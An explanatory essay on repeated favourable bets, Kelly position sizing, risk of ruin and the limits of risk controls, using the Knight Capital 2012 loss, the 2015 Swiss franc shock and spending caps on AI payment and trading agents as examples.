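Over lunch, Samuelson offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept if Samuelson let him make 100 such bets. He thought the law of large numbers would make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

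He was right about the odds. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and they lose money only if he wins 33 or fewer, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. But he could lose up to $10,000. Samuelson argued that a person shouldn't look only at the probability of a gain, because someone who always chooses the option more likely to leave him better off must accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. His preferences can also be circular. He prefers a likely small gain with a risk of a large loss to doing nothing, and doing nothing to a likely small loss with a chance of a large gain. Yet he prefers the second gamble to the first, because it turns out better about three-quarters of the time.

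Samuelson's own standard was *expected utility*. Utility measures how much each level of wealth is worth to a person, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse a particular bet at every level of wealth within some range, they must also refuse any sequence of independent bets of that kind that keeps their wealth within the range.

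The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever the colleague wins or loses in the first 99 bets, he would refuse another at the wealth he then has, so 99 bets are better for him than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. Each bet lowers his expected utility, so a series of them does too.

For the theorem to cover 100 bets, the colleague must refuse the single bet at every wealth level from $9,900 below his present one to $19,800 above it. Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying the theorem more broadly. If the single bet becomes acceptable at higher incomes, and losses at lower incomes are not infinitely painful, a long sequence of bets might be worth accepting.

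He concluded that an insurer doesn't reduce its risk by adding ships. Doubling the number of ships makes a loss less likely but doubles the largest possible loss. The risk to each owner falls if the insurer divides the same ships among more owners. The colleague should have asked for 100 bets, each a hundredth of the size.

| Offer | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss | Most he can lose |
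|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet of $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | 1 in 2 | $100 |
| 100 bets of $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 1 in 2,300 | $10,000 |
| 100 bets of $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | 1 in 2,300 | $100 |

Samuelson thought that anyone who maximises expected utility would accept a favourable bet if it were small enough, because a short stretch of the utility curve is almost straight. The one exception he allowed was a curve with a corner at the person's present wealth.

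If a firm lets the 52% model make 10,000 one-unit decisions instead of 100, the most it can lose rises from 100 units to 10,000. If it also cuts the stake to 0.01 units per decision, the most it can lose stays at 100 units, the average total gain stays at 4, and the standard deviation of that total falls from 10 to 1. This assumes that costs shrink with the stake. A fixed fee of 0.01 units per decision would reduce the average gain on a one-unit bet from 0.04 units to 0.03, but it would be 25 times the average gain on a 0.01-unit bet.

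### Was the colleague wrong?

Ross (1999) replied in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long sequence of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". His conditions are roughly that utility keeps rising without limit as gains grow and doesn't fall too steeply as losses mount.

The colleague would refuse one bet but accept two if each dollar above his present wealth added 1 to his utility and each dollar below it subtracted 2.5. The single bet then has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 250, or −25, so he refuses it. Two bets give him a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200. Their expected utility is 100 + 50 − 125, or +25, so he accepts them. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply because he refuses the single bet only near his present wealth. If he had just won $200, neither result of the next bet could leave him below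 his starting point, so he would accept it.

His utility curve has the corner that Samuelson mentioned. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, studied smooth curves on which people become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, a standard assumption in economics. He found that people need more wealth to accept a larger number of bets. If utility is −1/W, where W is wealth in dollars, a person with $400 is indifferent to the single bet, because ½ × (−1/600) + ½ × (−1/300) = −1/400. In whole dollars, the minimum wealth needed to accept is $401 for one bet, $435 for two and $1,103 for eleven. Someone with $410 would accept one bet and refuse two, the opposite of what Samuelson's colleague did.

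Whelan proved this for bets that are small relative to wealth and checked larger ones by calculation, considering only packages that would leave a person with at least $1. Losing eleven bets would cost $1,100, so by that point almost anyone who could cover the losses would accept. The colleague's answer fits this family of curves very badly. If he had $10,001, refusing the single bet would require a risk-aversion coefficient above 48, while accepting the package of 100 would require one below about 8.5 (the curve −1/W has a coefficient of 2). Whelan thinks the most likely explanation is loss aversion, a special dislike of losses, which would make refusing the single bet, rather than wanting 100, the odd choice.

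He also discusses Christian Gollier's result that people with such smooth curves may accept a bet they would refuse on its own if it is part of a sequence they can stop at any time. Samuelson held his colleague to all 100 tosses. A firm can usually switch off its model, so its position is often better than the colleague's.

Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, questions whether a rational person must maximise expected utility. He shows that the backward argument depends on *event-wise dominance*, the principle that if the future is divided into events and a person prefers one option whichever event occurs, he must prefer it overall. The events could be, for example, the possible results of the first 99 tosses. But each of these events leaves the hundredth toss open, and the extra bet wins in half of the complete outcomes, so the colleague has a reason to want it.

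Stefánsson illustrates the point with a lottery of 100 tickets. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. A cautious person who knew that the winning ticket was between 1 and 34 might take B because it would be certain to pay. Neither option pays if the ticket is above 34, so event-wise dominance requires him to choose B. But before the draw, A has a 33% chance of paying and B a 34% chance, and he may reasonably prefer A for its larger prize. Anyone who thinks this preference is rational has no reason to accept the principle, or Samuelson's conclusion.

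This defends the colleague's willingness to take the package better than it defends his refusal of the single bet. Stefánsson accepts Johanna Thoma's point that theories without event-wise dominance can give different answers depending on whether a bet is considered alone or together with all the other bets of a lifetime. A complete defence would have to justify considering the single bet alone. A firm that plans to run a model thousands of times would more naturally judge the whole run.

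Adding bets still differs from subdividing them, despite these replies. The disagreement is about sequences of bets whose possible losses are large compared with a person's wealth. Even Samuelson would have accepted a sequence that put little at risk in total.

### What the argument needs

The edge has to be real, and a short record can't show that it is. A model that tosses a coin has a 38% chance of being right at least 52 times in 100. Its chance of being right at least 5,200 times in 10,000 is only about 3 in 100,000, but a firm that tested 100,000 worthless models would still expect about three to pass. The CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management*, part of its 2026 curriculum for investment analysts, lists uncertainty about skill among the limitations of Grinold's law. Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2020) go further in *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active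 Management*, arguing from simulations that many uses of the law in designing portfolios are unreliable and even "self-defeating" because they ignore errors in the estimates. Their own investment firm hosts the article, but a simple example shows the same problem. Suppose each decision wins or loses one unit and costs 0.02 units to make. A firm that believes its model is right 52% of the time expects to gain 0.02 units per decision after costs, but if the true figure is 50.5%, it loses 0.01.

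Hoeffding's proof shows why the stakes must be bounded. The decisions must also be independent. If 10,000 decisions come in 100 batches, and all the decisions in a batch win or lose together, they amount to 100 bets of 100 units each, and the chance of a net loss returns to about one in three.

The firm also needs enough capital, because it may run out of money after 50 decisions even if its model would have put it ahead after 10,000. Let r be the chance that a firm using the 52% model ever falls one unit below its starting point. It loses the first bet, and so falls one unit immediately, with probability 0.48. Otherwise, with probability 0.52, it wins the first bet and must then fall two units, which has a chance of r². So r = 0.48 + 0.52r², and the solution that applies here is r = 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92. The chance of ever falling K units below the starting point is r to the power K.

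With 10 units of capital and one-unit stakes, the firm therefore has a 45% chance of eventually losing everything, despite its edge. With 50 units the chance is 1.8%, and with 100 it is about 1 in 3,000. Samuelson likewise noted that the managers of Monte Carlo can make a ruinous run of luck unlikely but never impossible. The firm with 10 units can reduce its risk of ruin to about 1 in 3,000 without raising more money by cutting each stake to a tenth of a unit.

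## How much should ride on each decision?

A firm with a real edge still has to choose its *position size*, the amount or fraction of its capital that it stakes on one decision. If it sized its bets to maximise expected money, it would stake everything it has every time, because each extra dollar staked on a favourable bet adds to the expected gain.

If the model is right 52% of the time at even odds, this policy multiplies the firm's expected capital by 1.04 with each decision. After ten decisions, expected capital is 1.48 times its starting value. But the firm has anything left only if all ten decisions were right, and the chance of that is 0.52^10, or about 1 in 690. In that case it has 1,024 times its starting capital, and this one outcome accounts for all of the expected capital. With more decisions, expected capital keeps rising while ruin becomes almost certain. Thorp (2006), in *The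 Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, adds that always staking the minimum is unattractive too, because it minimizes the expected gain along with the chance of ruin.

### Kelly's answer

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a stake between these extremes. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over an unreliable wire while he can still bet on them. The gambler stakes the same fraction f of his current capital each time. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after W wins and L losses

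capital = starting capital × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Over many bets, the share of wins approaches p, the probability of being right. The average growth per bet, measured in the logarithm of capital, therefore approaches

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Kelly chose the fraction f that maximizes this growth rate. The slope of the growth rate is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 2p − 1. At even odds, the Kelly stake therefore equals the edge, and for the 52% model it is 4% of capital.

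Growth peaks at a certain stake because a win and a loss of the same size don't cancel out. After one win and one loss, a firm that stakes 4% of its capital each time has 1.04 × 0.96, or 0.9984, of what it started with. At 8% it has 0.9936. Doubling the stake doubles the average gain but quadruples this loss, so for a small stake f the growth rate is about (edge × f) − f²/2. A firm that stakes c times the Kelly stake therefore gets about c(2 − c) of the maximum growth, which is three quarters at half the Kelly stake and approximately none at double.

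The table shows what happens to $1 over 10,000 decisions with the 52% model. The median is the result that half of all firms would beat.

| Stake | Average capital | Median capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,970 | $404 |
| 4% | $8.8 million | $2,990 |
| 8% | $75 trillion | $0.97 |
| 10% | $217 quadrillion | $0.00004 |

Average capital keeps rising with the stake because a few extremely lucky runs raise the average, but a firm that stakes 8% is more likely than not to end up with less than it started with.

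When a win pays b units for each unit staked and a loss costs the stake, the Kelly stake is the edge divided by b. For a given edge, longer odds therefore call for a smaller stake. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) compares bets that all have a 14% edge. The Kelly stake is 14% for the bet that wins 57% of the time at even odds, but only 2.8% for the one that wins 19% of the time at five to one. The paper also describes a lottery in which a player who picks unpopular numbers has an edge of 82.7%. Nearly all of that edge comes from prizes the player will almost never win, so someone with $10 million should buy only 65 one-dollar tickets.

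Kelly's rule is for people who can reinvest their winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His losses don't shrink his later bets, so he should put the dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected gain. A firm that gives a model the same small budget every week is in a similar position.

### How far capital can fall

A firm is less likely to be ruined if it stakes a fixed share of its capital rather than a fixed amount. Suppose a firm has 25 units of capital and always stakes one unit on the 52% model. Its first stake is 4% of its capital, but each loss makes the next stake a larger share of what remains, and the firm has about a 14% chance of eventually losing everything. If it always staked 4% of its current capital instead, its stake would shrink after each loss and its capital would never reach zero. In practice there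 is usually a minimum bet, but Thorp notes that the chance of ruin is negligible if the minimum is small relative to starting capital.

Never reaching zero is weak protection, however, since capital can still fall a long way. If a firm stakes c times the Kelly stake, with c below 2, the standard result for the chance that its capital ever falls to a fraction x of the starting amount is

P(ever falling to x) = x^(2/c − 1)

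At the full Kelly stake, the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever falling to half the starting capital is 50%. At half Kelly, the exponent is 3 and the chance is 12.5%. The chance of ever falling to a tenth of the starting capital is 10% at full Kelly and 0.1% at half Kelly.

The formula is another version of the gambler's ruin result for fixed stakes, in which the chance of ever falling K units was a number r raised to the power K. With proportional stakes, the logarithm of capital moves up and down in roughly equal steps, so a fall to the fraction x is a fall of ln(1/x) on that scale. The number e^(−2g/v) replaces r, where g is the growth rate and v is the variance of growth per decision. At c times the Kelly stake, 2g/v equals 2/c − 1 regardless of the model's edge. A more accurate model is therefore no safer at full Kelly, because the firm stakes more on it.

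| Stake on the 52% model | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (quarter Kelly) | 44% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 2% (half Kelly) | 75% | 12.5% | 89% |
| 4% (full Kelly) | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 6% | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| 8% (double Kelly) | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Staking 6% brings the same growth as staking 2%, but with a far higher chance of losing half the capital. Thorp found from his own experience, and from reports by many blackjack players, that most people strongly prefer to bet about half the Kelly stake, giving up a quarter of the growth for the extra safety.

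These chances come from a continuous-time model in which capital moves in tiny steps, without sudden jumps, and the investor can adjust the stake at every moment without costs or taxes. In the model, results are also independent, the investor knows the edge and the variance, neither changes, and cash earns no interest. The 52% model's steps are small enough for the formula to be a good approximation. The chances are for losses measured from the *starting* capital. A firm that plays for long enough will at some point lose half of its highest capital to date, even at half Kelly, although by then it may be much richer than when it began.

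A bettor can lose heavily even over many favorable bets. Ziemba reports a simulation in which a gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each with a 14% edge. In 1,000 runs at full Kelly, the median result was $17,269 and 166 runs ended with more than $100,000, but 130 failed to make a profit and the worst ended with $18. At half Kelly, the median was $8,043, only 46 runs failed to make a profit, and the worst ended with $145.

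### A model that is less accurate than the firm believes

If the 52% model is right only 51% of the time, its Kelly stake is 2%. A firm that stakes 4% is staking double Kelly, and its capital doesn't grow. The model still earns two cents on average for every dollar staked, so the bets are favourable, but the firm is staking too much on them. If the true accuracy is 50.5%, the edge is still positive, yet the median firm staking 4% loses 98% of its capital over 10,000 decisions. The median firm staking 1% gains 65% over the same number of decisions.

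It is easy to misjudge the hit rate by one percentage point, because the standard deviation of the observed rate is about 1.6 points after 1,000 decisions and still half a point after 10,000. Overestimating the edge also reduces growth more than underestimating it by the same factor. A firm that thinks its edge is half its true size gives up a quarter of the possible growth, while one that thinks its edge is twice its true size gives up all of it.

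The same mistake can occur on individual decisions. In Thorp's version of the rule, the probability of winning can change from one bet to the next, and each stake equals the edge on that bet. A firm would therefore stake 10% of its capital when its model reports a 55% chance of being right, and 2% when it reports 51%. If the model is poorly calibrated and is right only 52% of the time when it reports 55%, the firm loses almost all of its capital, as in the bottom row of the first table.

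Thorp thinks estimates of an edge in the stock market are more likely to be too high than too low. People find trading systems by searching through old data, so some of the apparent edge may be luck. A system that does work attracts other investors, whose trades reduce the profit, and the economy and the rules can change. He advises investors to assume the true edge is below their estimate and to stake less than the full Kelly amount.

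He followed that advice in 1994, when he and a computer scientist tested a sports-betting system with $50,000. They deliberately used conservative estimates of their edge and made a profit of $123,000 over 101 days of betting, compared with the roughly $89,000 the model had predicted. Thorp thinks luck explains at most part of the difference, because the estimates were low. One successful test isn't enough to tell how much of the difference was luck, but the low estimates would have made the stakes safer even if they had been unlucky.

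Investment portfolios have the same weakness. In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Ziemba and MacLean cite Chopra and Ziemba's finding that errors in estimates of average returns typically matter about 20 times as much as errors in covariances, which measure how investments move together. For an investor who follows Kelly's rule, that ratio rises to about 100, while errors in variances matter only about three times as much as errors in covariances. These ratios would differ for other portfolios, but they are consistent with the 52% model, in which a small error in the average gain eliminated all growth.

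For some bets, the full Kelly stake would alarm even someone who trusted the estimates. The investor Mohnish Pabrai gave one company's shares an 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but he invested 10%. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, call such large stakes the rule's main disadvantage and high long-run growth its main advantage.

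### Growth and utility

Samuelson, whose 1963 article had criticised his colleague's faith in repeated bets, also objected to Kelly's rule. He mainly argued that maximising growth also maximises expected utility only for a person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. In letters to Ziemba, he illustrated this with three imaginary investors called Tom, Dick and Harriet. They can invest in something that multiplies each dollar by 4 or by ¼, with equal probability, and keep the rest of their money in cash.

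Dick has logarithmic utility, so he invests half his capital in each round, which is the Kelly stake. Harriet is more cautious. Her utility is −1/W, where W is her wealth, and her best stake is two ninths of her capital. If she starts with $1 and copies Dick, she ends the first round with either $2.50 or $0.625. Her expected utility is ½ × (−0.4) + ½ × (−1.6), or −1, so the Kelly stake is worth no more to her than keeping her dollar in cash. Her own stake is worth as much to her as a certain gain of 11%.

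Playing more rounds doesn't make Dick's policy any better for Harriet. After ten rounds, she would still value copying him at only her original dollar, and her own policy at a guaranteed $2.87. Yet the median result of Dick's policy is $9.31, compared with $5.17 for hers. Harriet prefers her policy despite its lower median because her utility curve gives great weight to runs that go badly. Going from $1 to $10 raises her utility by 0.9, but falling from $1 to 10 cents lowers it by 9. Over a long enough game, Dick will almost certainly end up richer than Harriet. Samuelson accepted this, but denied that it gave her a reason to invest as Dick does.

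Ziemba concedes that this is correct and that no number of bets guarantees a good result, but he says the defenders of Kelly's rule never claimed otherwise, though he reports a suggestion that Samuelson may have been answering a remark in an early article by the economist Henry Latané. He argues that the rule usually produces far more wealth over a long series of favourable bets, and that investors can reduce the risk by staking a fraction of the Kelly amount. He also quotes Harry Markowitz, a founder of portfolio theory, who traces the disagreement to what a person's utility depends on. If it depends on final wealth, the growth-maximising stake can remain inferior however long the game lasts, but if it depends on the growth rate achieved, Kelly's rule becomes the best policy as the game gets longer.

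Thorp recommends the rule to people and institutions that reinvest over the long term, because two theorems show that Kelly's gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone using an essentially different strategy and reaches a distant financial goal in the shortest expected time. But getting ahead can take a very long time. Thorp calculates that if a bet wins 51% of the time, a full-Kelly gambler's lead over a half-Kelly gambler takes 160,000 bets to reach two standard deviations. That is 16 days for a program that trades 10,000 times a day and 16,000 years for an investor who makes ten decisions a year. An investor whose capital grows at 10% a year under full Kelly needs 80 years to be 98% sure of finishing ahead of the starting amount. The same formula gives about 36 years at half Kelly.

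He answers critics of these long waits by comparing two games, one with a 1% edge and the other with a 1.1% edge. It takes two million bets before the better game has an 84% chance of producing the better result, but a gambler should obviously still choose it. This is a good reply to the charge that slow advantages don't matter, but it doesn't answer Harriet, who rejects Dick's stake because of how she would fare in the worst runs, not because its advantage arrives late.

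The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. For investments whose returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Harriet's ideal stake is half Kelly, the same amount that Thorp's gamblers settled on. Samuelson also thought that her preferences fitted stock-market data well. The disagreement matters more for Tom, whose utility is the square root of wealth and who would stake double Kelly. Ziemba calls that overbetting, because a smaller stake offers both more growth and more safety. But it is the best stake by Tom's own measure, which gives more weight than Dick's to very large gains. Ziemba assumes that a person should care about growth and safety, and few firms would want to dispute that, since the median result of double Kelly is no growth.

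The physicist Ole Peters has used a related idea to criticise economics more broadly. He argues that people live through one sequence of gains and losses, so they should look at how wealth grows over time instead of averaging across all possible outcomes. With the 8% stake, the average result is $75 trillion, but the growth rate is about zero. His critics reply that expected utility theory doesn't require people to maximise average money, and that logarithmic utility already leads to the same choices when gains and losses compound. They add that a growth rate alone can't explain why people who face the same bets differ in how cautious they are.

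Kelly had anticipated part of this dispute. He wrote that he used the logarithm because logarithms of capital add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and that his reason had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. But he also granted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune, which is very close to Samuelson's objection.

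### Losses larger than the stake

In the formulas so far, the most a firm can lose on a decision is its stake. Some people told Thorp that there was no reason to consider anything else. He replied that an investor can lose far more than the amount bet by buying on credit or by selling borrowed shares, whose price can rise without limit before the investor has to buy them back. If a win gains b per unit staked and a loss costs a, the Kelly stake becomes

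f = (pb − (1 − p)a)/(ab)

This works if a is known, but it can fail when most losses equal the stake and a few are much larger. Suppose the 52% model gains one unit on 52% of its decisions and loses one unit on nearly all the others, but loses 50 units on one decision in 10,000. Its edge falls only from 4% to about 3.5%. But if the firm stakes 4%, the rare error costs it 200% of its capital, so it ends up owing as much as it had before the error. The chance of at least one such error in 10,000 decisions is 63%.

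The growth formula uses the logarithm of capital after each outcome, which is undefined if an error leaves the firm with zero or negative capital. This rules out any stake of 2% or more, however rare the error. A stake of about 1.6% maximises growth, but one such error still loses the firm 80% of its capital.

The average and the variance are not enough to determine how much to stake. In Thorp's continuous-time model, the Kelly stake is the edge divided by the variance. Even when both include the rare error, the formula gives a stake of 2.8%, at which the error would cost 140% of capital. This happens because the model has no sudden jumps, so the investor always has time to reduce the stake while losses are small.

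Real markets do jump. Using rough figures for the shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, Thorp calculated that the Kelly investor would hold shares worth 6.22 times her capital, most of them bought with borrowed money. He advised against it. In October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 23% in one day, and a fall of that size in Berkshire's shares would have cost this investor 143% of her capital. Investors who stake less than the full Kelly amount can still end up in debt. Ziemba and MacLean describe 3,000 simulated runs of 40 years in which investors could choose between American shares and government bills and change their holdings once a year. At 78% of Kelly the investors borrowed, and the worst run ended in debt. No run ended in debt at about half Kelly, where they didn't borrow.

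If the possible loss has no upper limit, any stake, however small, could lose more than the firm's capital, so the Kelly stake is zero. To delegate such decisions safely, a firm first needs a cap on losses that doesn't depend on the model, either from the contract's terms or from a risk limit that someone enforces.

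## What do risk limits guarantee?

A *risk limit* is a rule outside the model that caps the model's stakes, exposure or losses, or stops the model. Unlike the Kelly stake, it doesn't need a correct estimate of the edge, so it can protect a firm that is wrong about how good its model is. But the common limits cap different quantities, and each leaves some risk uncovered.

| Control | What it caps | What it leaves open |
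|---|---|---|
| Order-size limit | The amount staked on one decision | The number of decisions |
| Exposure limit | The total amount at stake at any moment | Repeated losses, as the model closes losing positions and opens new ones |
| Stop-loss | The loss on one position, by selling once the price falls to a set level | The price that the sale actually gets |
| Drawdown limit | The fall in capital from its highest level, by halting trading | Further losses on positions that are still open |
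| Rate limit | The number of decisions in a given period | The size of each decision |
| Kill switch | The time for which a faulty system keeps acting | Whatever the system did before somebody used the switch |

A computer can enforce an order-size or rate limit exactly, because it only has to compare two numbers and reject the order if it exceeds the limit. It can apply an exposure limit to new orders in the same way. A stop-loss is harder to enforce, because by the time it triggers, the firm already holds a losing position and needs a buyer to get out. The same is true of a drawdown limit if it is supposed to close positions as well as stop new ones.

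Drawdown limits also shut down good models. At the full Kelly stake, a rule that retires a model after it loses half its starting capital would retire a profitable model half the time.

### From one decision to the total

Without a cap on the total, a firm's loss bound depends on how quickly it can stop the system:

worst loss = decision rate × time needed to stop the system × largest loss per decision

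Suppose a purchasing agent can spend at most $100 on an order and can place ten orders a second. If its owner needs ten minutes to notice a fault and disconnect the agent, it can lose 10 × 600 × $100, or $600,000. A rate limit of one order a minute would reduce that to $1,000. A total budget of $5,000 would cap the loss at that amount, however fast the agent runs and however long the owner takes to respond.

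The formula is pessimistic in assuming that every decision goes wrong and loses as much as it can, but it is easy to put optimistic numbers into it. The decision rate has to be the system's maximum, since a faulty program may run far faster than usual. The time has to cover noticing that something is wrong, finding out which system is responsible and deciding to turn it off. The firm that ran system A in the opening example avoided estimating either number by checking the results after every 100 decisions, which capped the number of decisions directly.

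### Knight Capital

The fullest account of Knight Capital's loss on August 1, 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings. The firm handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, sent one or more smaller "child" orders to the market to fill each "parent" order.

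In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

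Power Peg originally had its own limit, a counter that stopped the child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. So when orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server, the server kept sending child orders without counting the shares Knight had already traded.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or around 19,000 trades per order. The average trade was for about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115, so an ordinary cap on order size would have blocked almost none of them. But the router made about 1,500 trades a second, so Knight lost roughly $170,000 a second. It finished with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and bets against others of about $3.15 billion. Its total loss was over $460 million,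 more than the $440 million that Srivastava and Sah used.

Knight limited the price of each order to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. That limit didn't apply to these 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened, and it wouldn't have stopped an endless stream of orders at normal prices. The firm had no automatic cap on the total across orders. The trades piled up in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router in its first second. The same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

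Knight had equally poor control over how long it took to stop the system. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, issued no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

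The SEC observes that a second technician's check could have prevented the episode at Knight, but such a check makes only one kind of fault rarer. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices, and its fixes addressed that particular problem. An enforced cap on Knight's total exposure would have limited the losses whether the fault was old code, test data or something nobody had thought of.

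### What the SEC requires

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force. The SEC adopted it in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Most brokers had to comply from July 2011.

The rule requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, in total for each customer and for the firm. The controls must also block orders that fall outside set price or size ranges, whether individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker also needs controls for its other regulatory duties. It must keep a written description of these controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply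 with the rule.

The rule lets the broker set the thresholds, and it requires the controls to be "reasonably designed", which does not guarantee a limit on losses. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they met the standard, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

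### When the price jumps past the stop

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, buying euros when necessary. On January 15, 2015, it stopped without warning. The euro briefly fell to about 0.85 francs on some trading platforms before recovering to about one franc.

Suppose a trader had bought €100,000 at 1.2010 francs per euro and set a stop-loss at 1.1990, intending to risk 200 francs. But a stop-loss is only an instruction to sell at the next available price once the market reaches the trigger, and that morning there were almost no buyers between 1.19 and much lower prices. If he sold at 1.00, he would have lost 20,100 francs, about 100 times what he had intended to risk. If his deposit was 2% of the position, or about 2,400 francs, he would have lost all of it and owed his broker another 17,700 francs.

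Many customers lost more than their deposits and owed their brokers the difference, which the brokers had to cover. FXCM, a large American currency broker for private investors, said its customers owed it about $225 million, and it survived with a $300 million loan from another company. The British arm of Alpari, a rival, became insolvent.

Setting a minimum price for the sale doesn't solve this, because the sale may never happen, leaving the trader with the falling euros. An option to sell at 1.19 fixes his largest loss in advance if the option's seller can pay, but the trader has to buy the option. The other reliable protection is a smaller position without borrowed money. A trader who buys €1,000 with 1,201 francs of his own can't lose more than those 1,201 francs.

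### Limits on an estimated loss

Many firms limit their traders by *value at risk*. A position's 99% value at risk is an estimate of the loss it has a 99% chance of not exceeding. *Expected shortfall* at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The two systems from the opening example show how much the measures can differ. System A makes one $100 error per 100 decisions, and system B makes one $1 million error per million decisions.

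| Over 10,000 decisions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 99% value at risk | about $12,400 | $0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | about $12,800 | $1 million |

B's value at risk is zero because it has a slightly more than 99% chance of making no errors. Under a value-at-risk limit of $10,000, a trader could run B but not A. If the firm ran two copies of B, the chance of an error would be 2%, and the value at risk would rise from zero to $1 million. Expected shortfall would barely change, since the worst 1% of cases already included an error. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its capital rules for banks' trading, in part because value at risk doesn't capture the size of extreme losses.

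Expected shortfall is the better measure, but neither measure limits the actual loss. Both are calculated from estimated probabilities. A firm that has seen B make 10,000 decisions without an error might estimate the probability of an error as zero, and would then report an expected shortfall of zero. An order-size limit doesn't have this weakness, because nobody has to estimate the size of an order.

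### When many firms have the same limit

A limit that protects one firm can cause trouble when many firms hold the same assets. Suppose a firm has $10 million of capital and borrows $40 million to hold $50 million of shares. Its risk limit caps its shareholding at five times its capital. If the price falls by 4%, the shares are worth $48 million and the firm's capital is $8 million. The limit is now $40 million, so the firm has to sell $8 million of shares, a sixth of what it holds.

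One firm's sale may barely affect the price, but if a hundred similar firms sell together and push the price down by another 3%, the firm loses a further $1.2 million and has to sell another $4.8 million of shares. During the crash of October 1987, many institutions used "portfolio insurance", a strategy meant to limit losses by selling automatically as prices fell. The presidential task force that investigated the crash attributed part of the fall to this selling.

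The limit still helps the firm that follows it. In the example, that firm has lost $3.2 million after both falls, while a firm that ignored its limit and kept all its shares would have lost $3.44 million. The harm comes from the combined effect of the firms' sales, which no single firm can avoid by keeping its own shares.

Abolishing limits would probably make matters worse. Without a limit, the same firm could borrow enough to hold $150 million of shares. A fall of less than 7% would then wipe out its capital, and its lenders would want to sell all the shares. A better remedy is to stay well inside the limit in normal times. If the firm held only three times its capital in shares, the price could fall by almost 17% before the limit forced it to sell any. A limit that only blocks new purchases never forces a sale.

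### Language models with money

Companies have begun to put caps of this kind on AI agents that make payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, lets a user sign a mandate with a price limit and other conditions before the agent shops on its own. Each payment token that Stripe introduced that month for purchases through ChatGPT works with a single seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. Because a token limits only what one seller can charge, a user whose agent can obtain many tokens still needs a cap on the total.

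Public evidence about how agents behave under such caps comes mostly from trading. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six language models $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as the next day's temperature. The software limited each model to putting 15% of its account into any one market and rejected trades it couldn't pay for. The models couldn't borrow or move money between accounts, so the most they could lose together was $60,000. After 57 days, each model had lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money, and together they had lost about $14,400.

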